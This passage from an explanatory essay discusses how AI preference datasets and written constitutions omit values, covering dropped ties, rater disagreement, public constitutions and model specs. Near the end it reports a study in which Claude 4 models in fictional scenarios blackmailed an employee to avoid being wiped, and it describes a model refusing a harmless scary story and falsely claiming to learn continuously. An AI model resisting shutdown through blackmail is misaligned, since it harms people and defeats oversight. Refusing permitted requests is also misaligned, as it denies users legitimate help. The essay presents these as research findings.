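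Developers may also choose prompts that target a model's weaknesses. As its Llama 3 models improved, Meta gave annotators more complex prompts in areas where the models lagged. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it shifts the data away from requests the model already handles well, much as DailyDilemmas left out actions that nearly everyone would judge alike.

The group of raters can be very small. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. Bai and colleagues selected workers mainly for the quality of their writing, and found that they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Many of them might have objected to a made-up link, but the data can't include that objection if they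 never clicked.

Some of this noise averages out. The largest reward model was trained only on the crowdworkers' choices, yet it matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

Most datasets can't be used to check how much the choice of raters matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that datasets with several raters per item and separate labels for each are scarce. PRISM, a well-known dataset, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same answer. *Whose Gold?* examines MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair. Replacing one group with the other left the ranking of six chatbots unchanged, but the groups often disagreed about individual answers. The choice of raters therefore matters little for ranking those chatbots, but it matters more for training a reward model, which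 learns from the individual answers.

### Users who volunteer their opinions

Chatbot users also supply ratings. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no incentive to choose carefully. They propose estimating how attentive each user is and training only on the choices of attentive users.

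Their method draws the two answers from different models, A and B. If p is the share of people who would prefer A's answer, a user picks it with probability

1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness. A user with an η of 0 is tossing a coin. If p is 70%, a fully attentive user picks A 70% of the time and a user with an η of 0.2 picks it 54% of the time.

As in Xing's model of attention, choices alone can't separate η from p, so Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate p. The simplest version of the method also assumes that p is the same for every user. Under this assumption, a careful user who likes B's plainer style as often as A's will seem to be choosing at random, and the filter will discard her choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users when the assumption fails, which could reduce this error.

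The method starts from choices that users made, so it can't correct for users who dismissed the question. If chatbot users skip comparisons they feel neutral about, as Yahoo's listeners did with songs, many judgments that two answers are equally good will be missing from the data before the developer discards anything.

### Comparisons that developers discard

Anthropic's crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred one answer to another. Bai and colleagues excluded ties and comparisons given the weakest preference rating, then weighted the rest equally. A mild preference for one joke over another could therefore count as much as a firm objection to an insult.

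Meta's annotators for Llama 3 rated the preferred answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Chen, Yang and colleagues report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) that Meta trained with DPO only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs with similar responses. For Qwen2, Alibaba used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers, so it rarely formed close pairs.

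Academic researchers often leave out ties too. About 26% of the individual judgments in MultiPref are ties, and *ResponseRank* excluded them from both training and evaluation. The paper lists this as a limitation, since ties could indicate that a difference is small.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the leading developers still discard close pairs. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents on six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The documents mostly explained how annotators compared answers, with little about how developers chose prompts or filtered the data. Recent documents often didn't disclose how developers collected human feedback at all. The practice continues in published research. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (October 2026) dropped ties from its main analysis of MultiPref, though it also reported results with each tie counted as half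 a win. The differences were small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

Developers increasingly use software to discard some preference pairs before training. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common rules for choosing which pairs to keep. One keeps pairs whose two responses get very different scores from a reward model, and the other keeps pairs that the language model being trained barely distinguishes. These rules can conflict, so Huang and colleagues subtract the language model's margin between the two responses from the reward model's margin and keep the pairs with the highest results. Two models trained on the top 40% of pairs under this combined rule did better than models trained on pairs chosen with either rule alone.

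Filtering out pairs of answers that a reward model scores alike can make an earlier omission permanent. If the reward model has learned to give honesty no weight, it will score two answers alike when they differ only in honesty. The filter will then tend to discard that pair, although a person who looked at it could have corrected the reward model.

### Three ways to count a tie

Suppose people compare answers A and B 100 times. A wins 30 comparisons, B wins 10, and 60 are ties. An answer's strength is e raised to its Bradley–Terry score. Dropping the ties leaves 30 wins for A and 10 for B, so A's strength is three times B's.

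Another method is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Chatbot Arena has done, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). A then has 60 wins and B has 40, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Forcing people to choose has the same effect on average if they pick at random when they see no difference.

Two older models treat a tie as a third outcome. Davidson (1970) required the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal the ratio of their strengths, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

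P(A wins) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

Here ν controls how common ties are. The example fits exactly with a = 3, b = 1 and ν = 1.73. The odds are again 3 to 1, as they would be for any number of ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains why by splitting the judgment into two steps. The first determines whether either answer wins, and the second determines which one. Dropping ties removes information only about the first step.

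Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed instead that people perceive a difference, with some error, and declare a tie whenever it falls below a threshold:

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(B wins) = b / (b + νa)

With b set at 1, the first equation gives a / (a + ν) = 0.3 and the second gives 1 / (1 + νa) = 0.1. Solving them gives a = 1.96 and ν = 4.58, so the odds are only 1.96 to 1. A small advantage looks large here because a high threshold hides all but the extreme judgments. Similarly, a small difference in average height between two towns can produce a large difference in how many people are over seven feet tall.

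| Treatment of the 60 ties | Strength odds | Difference in scores | A's share of wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Davidson's model | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Rao and Kupper's model | 1.96 to 1 | 0.68 | 66% |
| Half a win each, or a coin toss | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 60% |

Dropping the ties does not distort the estimated odds if Davidson's model is right, but it exaggerates the preference for A if Rao and Kupper's is right. Under Rao and Kupper's model, forcing people to choose understates the preference. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this model, the learned difference in scores is always smaller than the true one if people choose at random between answers they consider equal.

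Even if dropping ties gives the right odds, it hides how often people have a preference. A record of 75 wins for A, 25 for B and no ties would also give odds of 3 to 1, but everybody in that record prefers one of the answers, whereas most people in the original example have no preference. A system trained only on the wins can't distinguish the two cases, and may give as much weight to a difference that rarely matters to anyone as to one that everybody notices.

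### What people mean by a tie

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, where roughly 30–40% of contests are draws. They tested rating systems that move two models' ratings closer together after a draw, as chess rating systems do. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later contests by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the system, even though those contests included draws.

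GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 user requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often they drew. If both models correctly name the capital of France, the draw is better evidence that the question is easy than that the models are equally capable.

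*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) concludes from Chatbot Arena data that dropping ties makes differences between models look easier to detect than they are. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, ties were more common when the models were closely matched (the correlation between tie rate and winning margin was −0.575).

The two results may be compatible. The second study averages hundreds of votes for each pair of models, which removes most of the variation between requests. A modest effect of closeness can then produce a strong correlation, even though it would hardly help predict a single vote. Both studies also measure how close two models are overall, while training a reward model requires knowing how close two particular answers are. Two equally good chatbots can give very different answers to the same question.

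A tie can record a routine decision. When raters call two polite answers to a simple request a tie, they indicate that the remaining differences don't matter to them. Without such pairs, a reward model has little evidence about which differences to ignore. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an advanced reward model on the MultiPref dataset. On average, the model gave the response it scored higher an 84% chance of winning when raters agreed on a winner, and still gave it a 76% chance when most raters had declared a tie.

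### Whether training on ties helps

Adding pairs of outputs that are close in quality to the training data can make a model worse. Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarization. For translation, they had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Ordinary DPO did worse when the training data included tied pairs with the slightly better version marked as the winner.

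When the researchers replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with Davidson's or Rao and Kupper's and labeled the tied pairs as ties, the loss in performance disappeared. The ties also kept the trained model closer to the original, probably because a tie does not train the model to change how it chooses between two answers.

Liu and colleagues likewise found that a model trained with Rao and Kupper's formula did better than one trained with Bradley–Terry on data that included ties. But language models labeled those ties, and the ties in Chen and colleagues' experiments came from automatic scores. The results show that the formulas work, but not that ties declared by people would improve what a model learns about their values.

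Raters' statements of how strongly they prefer an answer may add little to the training of reward models. *ResponseRank* trained reward models on MultiPref using different indications of preference strength. Using agreement among the four raters raised scores on a separate test by 3 percentage points over ordinary training. Using the raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised scores by only 0.6 points, which is not statistically significant. Bai and colleagues may therefore have lost little by giving all the remaining comparisons equal weight, although a better method might make more use of the statements.

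### When raters disagree

A dataset can also lose judgments after several people have rated the same pair. Developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, so a vote of three to two produces the same label as a vote of five to zero. The public release of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset left out examples with high disagreement. Court records, by contrast, tend to overrepresent close cases.

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Raters preferred different answers in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, with some disagreements having several causes.

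| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
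| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, when asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and neither length is an error.

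A wrong guess about how long an answer should be does little harm, since the user can ask for a shorter one. Other disagreements concern values more directly. In one MultiPref example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer lists some, and the other says that physical discipline is never acceptable. The HelpSteer2 sample had no disagreements about safety, probably because the dataset contains few requests that raise safety concerns.

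Reward models trained in the usual way don't reproduce these divisions. Zhang and colleagues found that these models favored one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even if the training data included every rater's label. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would learn to give one side's answer with confidence. The researchers then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and these models were better at recognizing answers that people would disagree about.

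### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't express a preference, which would weaken the case for keeping every judgment. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call an answer with no real opinion behind it a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

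Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behavior in PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one participant gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Since all 44 cases were inconsistent, the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

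The researchers also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. Less consistent raters also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. For 18.6% of requests, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

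Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent ratings bias the results instead of canceling out. The figure shows that filtering changes the results, but not that it makes the verdicts better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent, so the filter may favor people with strict views or a habit of giving extreme ratings. The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, which is evidence against the filter excluding an identifiable group. It could still remove many people who honestly find the requests less harmful. The researchers say nobody has yet tested whether filtering improves a reward model.

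### Choices that raters don't remember

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters for choice blindness, psychologists' term for failing to notice that one's choice has been swapped. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer under a heading that said the person had selected it. Participants reported the swap in only 9% of the 200 trials, though they may have noticed others without mentioning them.

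In one trial, a participant chose an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment is good evidence against relying on the reasons raters write down, but weaker evidence that their choices were meaningless. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so people had to remember unfamiliar text, and someone can choose carefully but soon forget the details. Some people's explanations also fit the answer they had originally chosen better than the one on the page, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. To find out whether the choices were stable, Wu would have had to ask people to choose from the same pairs again.

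Wu also reversed labels in Anthropic's dataset to test how wrong labels affect small reward models. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing those on the clearest 30% did much less harm. This supports the developers who discard close pairs, but it probably exaggerates the danger, because raters who choose at random between similar answers mislabel only about half the pairs, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group.

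### Separating values from noise

One reason to discard close or disputed comparisons is that many are guesses. But others express indifference, or a conflict between people who know what they want, and a filter based on agreement would remove these too. For example, it would discard a dispute over disciplining pets along with random ratings of a greeting.

Asking raters the same question twice helps separate differences in values from inconsistent answers. If one rater always prefers the answer that rejects physical discipline and another always prefers the list of methods, their disagreement is probably about values. If both raters' preferences change from one week to the next, the developer can give their answers less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the questions to limit the cost, though they don't know how many repeats would be enough.

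Asking raters the same question again doesn't catch every problem. Two raters can each be consistent but mean different things by "helpful", such as informative and comforting. Repeated ties are also ambiguous, because a rater may overlook the same subtle error every time. A developer could add separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell" to distinguish approval from uncertainty, though this would require one more click. A rater who has missed an error will still press "both good", so the developer would also need an expert to check some of those pairs.

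## Constitutions written for countries and for AI models

Developers who don't want to infer values from ratings can write them down as principles, but readers may conclude that anything missing from the list doesn't count. Americans argued about this problem while deciding whether to adopt their Constitution. The text delegates signed in 1787 had no bill of rights, and many people opposed it for that reason.

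James Wilson, a delegate to Pennsylvania's ratifying convention, argued there that adding a list of rights to the Constitution would be dangerous, because everyone would presume that the people had given the government power over any right left off the list. Alexander Hamilton argued similarly in *The Federalist* No. 84 (1788) that, because the Constitution gave the new government no power over the press, a clause forbidding it to restrict the press would suggest that it could otherwise regulate newspapers.

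### What people infer from an omission

The inference that Wilson and Hamilton feared is often reasonable. If a sign at a parking lot exempts ambulances and fire engines from the fee, other drivers will assume they have to pay. Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius*, after a Latin maxim that mentioning one thing excludes others. It resembles Grice's maxim of quantity, since a cooperative writer who knew of more exemptions would have listed them.

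The strength of an inference from an omission depends on how likely the drafters were to list the missing item. Suppose a claimed right has an even chance of being one that people hold. If the drafters list 90% of the rights people hold and nothing else, a claimed right missing from the list has a 9% chance of being one that people hold. If they list 5% of those rights, the chance is 49%, so the omission is almost no evidence against the claim.

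Drafters are especially likely to leave out rights that nobody seems to threaten. When the House of Representatives debated the right of assembly in 1789, Theodore Sedgwick objected that the right was self-evident, and that the House might as well declare a man's right to wear his hat. John Page replied that authorities had forced a man to take off his hat. A right that seems too obvious to list in one period can therefore be contested in another.

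James Madison worried that listing some rights would imply that people had no others, and he considered this one of the most plausible arguments he had heard against a list. He drafted a clause to answer it, which became the Ninth Amendment. It provides that the listing of certain rights "shall not be construed to deny or disparage others retained by the people". The amendment doesn't identify those other rights, and courts have rarely relied on it to decide a case. A similar sentence in an AI constitution could keep a model from treating unlisted values as worthless, but the model would have to learn those values from somewhere else.

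### From 1,127 proposals to 75 principles

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses principles phrased as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." A model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the developer uses these choices in training much like human ratings. Companies usually write the principles themselves, but Huang, Liao and colleagues collected them from the public in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

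They recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because earlier trials without this screen had produced more spam. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own.

The researchers wrote 21 starting statements because people in trials without examples were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, and the instructions invited people to add a rule if a good one was missing. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

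| Step | What remained | Why the researchers removed or combined items |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,127 statements | – |
| Moderation | 275 statements | Duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or badly phrased |
| Vote | 95 distinct ideas | Too little agreement across groups |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | Overlap between statements |

Moderation removed three quarters of the statements. Removing duplicates keeps a popular idea from dominating the list, but it also erases evidence of how many people thought of it. A norm that 50 people proposed independently would appear once, just like a norm that only one person proposed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every principle equal weight even though people probably care more about some than others.

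The moderators also removed some statements, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because training on principles couldn't implement them. Readers can't tell from that statement's absence from the final constitution whether the public supported it.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used an algorithm to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, then scored each statement:

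score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to pass, which requires 85% agreement in each group if both support it equally. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 99% of group A and 70% of group B agree with a statement. About 89% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.69 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes.

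Caputo describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule is stricter, because the smaller group can block a statement that most people support. It offers less protection to people whose views are too rare to form a group. A "pass" also lowers the score, so a statement can fail because people are unsure about it rather than opposed to it.

The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as the one Anthropic was then using for its Claude models, which made the two easier to compare. They did not base it on a view about how much agreement is enough. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half of the moderated statements were rejected. If both groups supported a statement equally, a score of 0.70 means that about 84% of each group agreed with it, so many of the rejected statements may have been popular.

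### Values too divisive to pass or too obvious to propose

The vote removed divisive values. Participants split over two statements the researchers had written, one that an AI should put the common good before individual preferences and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers had marked eight of their 21 starting statements as potentially controversial. The final constitution has a close counterpart to only one of these, the statement against conspiracy theories, and has none even for "The AI should act in support of democracy."

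Leaving out disputed values is reasonable in a document meant to express common ground. But someone who reads only the 75 principles can't tell whether participants considered the conflict between liberty and the common good and disagreed about it, or whether nobody raised it.

The constitution still includes many obvious values, with principles against violence, bullying and threatening humanity. Its principle against sexual harassment began as a participant's proposal, "Never sexually harass". But the principle against torture, slavery and cruelty began as one of the researchers' own statements, which they had based on Anthropic's constitution, so we can't know whether any participant would have thought to propose it.

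Other obvious values are missing. Neither constitution mentions animals or keeping promises. Anthropic's includes a principle that the model should prefer answers that would be unobjectionable if shared with children, which Huang and colleagues list among the principles with no close match in the public constitution. Americans probably do care what chatbots tell children. Perhaps nobody proposed such a rule, or moderation or the vote removed it. The researchers published their data, so others could check which happened.

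The evidence is stronger for the loss of divisive values than for the loss of obvious ones, because the record includes statements that people rejected but not statements that nobody proposed. To look for missing obvious values, a researcher could take rules of thumb from Social Chemistry that nearly everyone accepts and count how many have a counterpart in the public constitution.

### What the public constitution changed

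Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with no other differences. The models scored about equally on tests of language and mathematics. Ratings from people who chatted with both showed no significant difference in helpfulness and only a borderline one in harmlessness. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because the public constitution called for accessibility and Anthropic's did not.

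It also answered some questions that the other model avoided. When asked whether the moon landings were fake, it explained the evidence that they were real, while the other model said it had no view. This fits the public constitution's emphasis on facts and objectivity.

A model can apply a principle too broadly when the exceptions are left unstated. One public principle is to choose the response that is "least scary". When a user requested a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public principles declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one. People who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary were probably not thinking of someone who wants a ghost story. That exception was too obvious to write down, so the model was trained on the rule without it.

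Rewording may have caused another error. A statement about learning from mistakes became an instruction to choose the response that most indicates such learning. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model answered "Absolutely!" and said it was continuously learning, although it did not learn from its conversations. The people who supported the original statement may have wanted the developers to improve the AI rather than have it claim to learn.

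The researchers designed many of the prompts to bring out differences, so these examples aren't a fair sample. They had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also trained both models on the same set of harmful prompts, which they think may not have suited the public principles. If two answers treat disabled people equally well, a principle about disability gives no reason to choose between them, so it can't affect training on that pair.

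### Principles inferred from rankings

People may find it easier to judge an answer than to state a rule. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of several prompts. The participants did not review OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and OpenAI looked for differences between the model's rankings and the participants'.

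The two agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI had picked prompts whose ideal answer may be subjective, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher.

This selection left out most routine cases at the start. OpenAI later proposed changes only from preferences that participants shared, which left out the most divisive questions. Leaving out routine cases had a limited effect on routine norms because the company was revising an existing document that already covered some of them.

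Rankings and explanations can also reveal concerns that people didn't state as rules. A researcher who read the responses to one conversation inferred that people would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. An automated method for proposing changes missed this. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, so it couldn't confirm such inferences.

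Inverse Constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from existing preference data. A language model suggests principles that could explain people's choices between answers. The method groups similar suggestions, tests how well each one predicts the recorded choices, and keeps the best. These form a short constitution, which another model uses to try to reproduce the original choices.

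This makes the method useful for auditing a dataset. If "choose the longer answer" predicts the ratings well, developers can see that they may be training a model to ramble. But the method can recover only values that affected the recorded choices, so it would miss honesty if every answer in the data were honest. It also misses judgments that the developer discarded before training. Because the method favors principles that explain many choices, it may leave out one that matters greatly but applies to only a few.

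### Instructions for unforeseen cases

Companies now write much longer documents, partly to help models handle cases that no one foresaw. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that relies more on explanation and judgment than on strict rules. It includes a short list of things Claude must never do, such as help create biological weapons. Anthropic adds that the list does not include everything Claude should never do, and this caveat serves the same purpose as the Ninth Amendment.

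Where the constitution leaves a question open, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, considering its text, its explanations and the company's broader intentions. Anthropic also wants Claude to have a strong default of respecting norms that most people share, such as opposing lying and torture and keeping commitments. Neither of the constitutions that Huang and colleagues compared includes the norm of keeping commitments. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect standards that users hold but might not mention, such as keeping a program in the same programming language.

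OpenAI puts more weight on explicit rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company concedes that a written constitution can't anticipate every case and compares interpreting the Spec to case law. The Spec has some rules that users can't override and many defaults that they can. It also includes sample answers, often to hard prompts near an important boundary. Like the lawsuits in Priest and Klein's model, these samples help show where the boundary is but don't represent ordinary requests.

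In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

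The new Spec limits that judgment. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, because a capable model is most useful in cases people "did not fully anticipate". The same passage warns against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user might regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can raise the concern, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. OpenAI applies the same approach to gaps in the Spec itself.

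The October version also added a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A default like this can cover millions of routine situations in a few words, but only if the model knows the norms and recognizes when they apply. In Abrams and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 was much better at picking the clean mug or other expected object when it had a list of the norms. GPT-4.1 is now an old model. A general reminder might also have helped it almost as much as the list, but the test didn't include one.

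When a developer deletes a principle from its guidance for models, readers can't tell whether the developer no longer wants it or now takes it for granted, unless the developer explains the deletion. In October, OpenAI retired much of its style guidance, including sections that told models to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. The deletion could mean that OpenAI no longer wants these traits, but developers also delete guidance that has become unnecessary. OpenAI noted in March that an earlier rule had told models to show their work on calculations, and that newer models learn to do so without it.

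Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new sample answers are too easy to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. This criticism is fair for samples meant to explain hard trade-offs, but easy samples still have some use because they record settled judgments that most documents leave out.

### Tests for conflicts and ambiguity

Even a value that appears in a constitution can leave a model without clear guidance. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (Luxi He and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently a panel of interpreters applied written principles to 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Rewriting ambiguous principles made the judgments more consistent, and so did instructions on how to interpret the principles.

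Consistent interpretation helps users predict what a model will do, but it doesn't prove that the interpretation is right. Interpreters can agree because they all overlook the same exception. For example, they might all read a rule against scary answers as forbidding ghost stories.

Kolt and colleagues suggest borrowing the canons of interpretation, the conventions judges use to read unclear laws. Some of these could help a model resolve ambiguity. But *expressio unius* is also one of the canons, and a model that applied it to a list of values would make the inference that Wilson feared. Developers who use the canons would need to exclude *expressio unius* or add a clause like the Ninth Amendment.

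Another 2025 paper, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts between principles. Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated scenarios in which a model must choose between two legitimate values, then compared the answers of twelve leading models. In more than 70,000 scenarios the models behaved very differently. This disagreement was a good predictor of problems in the specifications, including contradictory principles and ambiguous passages.

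Differences between companies' models don't always indicate a gap, since the companies may want different behavior. Disagreement among models that one company trained on the same specification is better evidence. The method is also poorly suited to finding obvious values that a specification omits. If every model respects such a value, or every model ignores it, their answers will agree and the test will not flag the scenario.

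### Whether models already know the obvious norms

Most of these omissions would do little harm if models had already learned the obvious norms from ordinary text. A constitution would then need to cover only what is unusual about an AI system and what people dispute. In support of this view, Strimling and colleagues found that language models predicted Americans' judgments of everyday behavior better than any individual participant did.

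Experiments with very short constitutions also support this. *C3AI* (2025) cites research by Sandipan Kundu and colleagues, who found that training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants. Such broad principles can work only if the model already has some idea of what is good for people. More specific principles helped steer finer details of behavior.

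Neither constitution in Huang and colleagues' study mentions animals. But when a user asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the model trained on the public constitution answered that they are cruel and that every dog deserves to live without fear of violence. The principle against cruelty may have contributed to this answer, although participants probably had people in mind.

Anthropic's models provide a harder test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios. In one, a model handling a company's email reads that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and plans to wipe the model. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

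The models did this even though their training data included text saying that blackmail is wrong. In one sample, a model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and that the situation was an ethical gray area, but gave priority to its assigned goal. Soares described this gap between representing a value and giving it weight in a decision.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behavior largely to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the scenarios had the model act on its own with software tools. They argue that where the training gave too little guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned from text before any safety training, treating the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude,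 which fits this explanation.

Reporting bias makes the explanation more plausible. Few people would write or read a novel about an AI that answers email until its owner switches it off. If a model learns much of how AIs behave from fiction, its examples will include far more betrayals than uneventful days at work. Its training text can contain both the norm against blackmail and many examples of machines that break similar norms.

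The researchers then tried several ways to fill the gap. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
| Examples of good advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

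The first set of examples showed the right action every time but helped only a little. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice examples worked best, even though the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI. The researchers also needed far less of this data, but its quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

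In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't directly mention the test scenarios. They expect more such training to reduce the rate further.

These results support part of the claim that models already know the obvious norms. Developers didn't have to list every situation in which blackmail would be wrong, because training on reasons carried over to situations that the examples didn't cover. But the original failures are strong evidence that learning a norm from ordinary text isn't enough to make a model follow it. Good examples without reasons also had only a small effect, which suggests that training on records of routine conduct may do little, since they usually show what people did and not why.

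The scenarios were fictional, and the experiments used models that are now outdated. Anthropic has applied these methods to its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the same tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they didn't test. Blackmail is also much more obviously wrong than handing someone a dirty mug. A model might learn to stop and think in a dramatic dilemma but still miss a small norm because nothing about the situation seems to call for thought.

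Prior knowledge helps least with the values that Huang and colleagues' participants disagreed about. A model can learn from text that people value both individual liberty and the common good, but that knowledge doesn't establish which should prevail when they conflict. OpenAI similarly argues in its March explanation that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make. Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify how to rank their stated objectives when they conflict, and Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. If neither the public nor the developer chooses, the model's answer will depend on the balance its training happened to produce.

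## Learning unstated preferences from surroundings and conduct

People rarely write about walking around a vase, but the unbroken vase suggests that they wanted to avoid breaking it. A system could therefore look for evidence of people's values in the state of their surroundings, what they do, and how they treat someone who breaks a rule. This evidence can exist even when nobody disputes, explains or records a decision.

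### What an unbroken vase reveals

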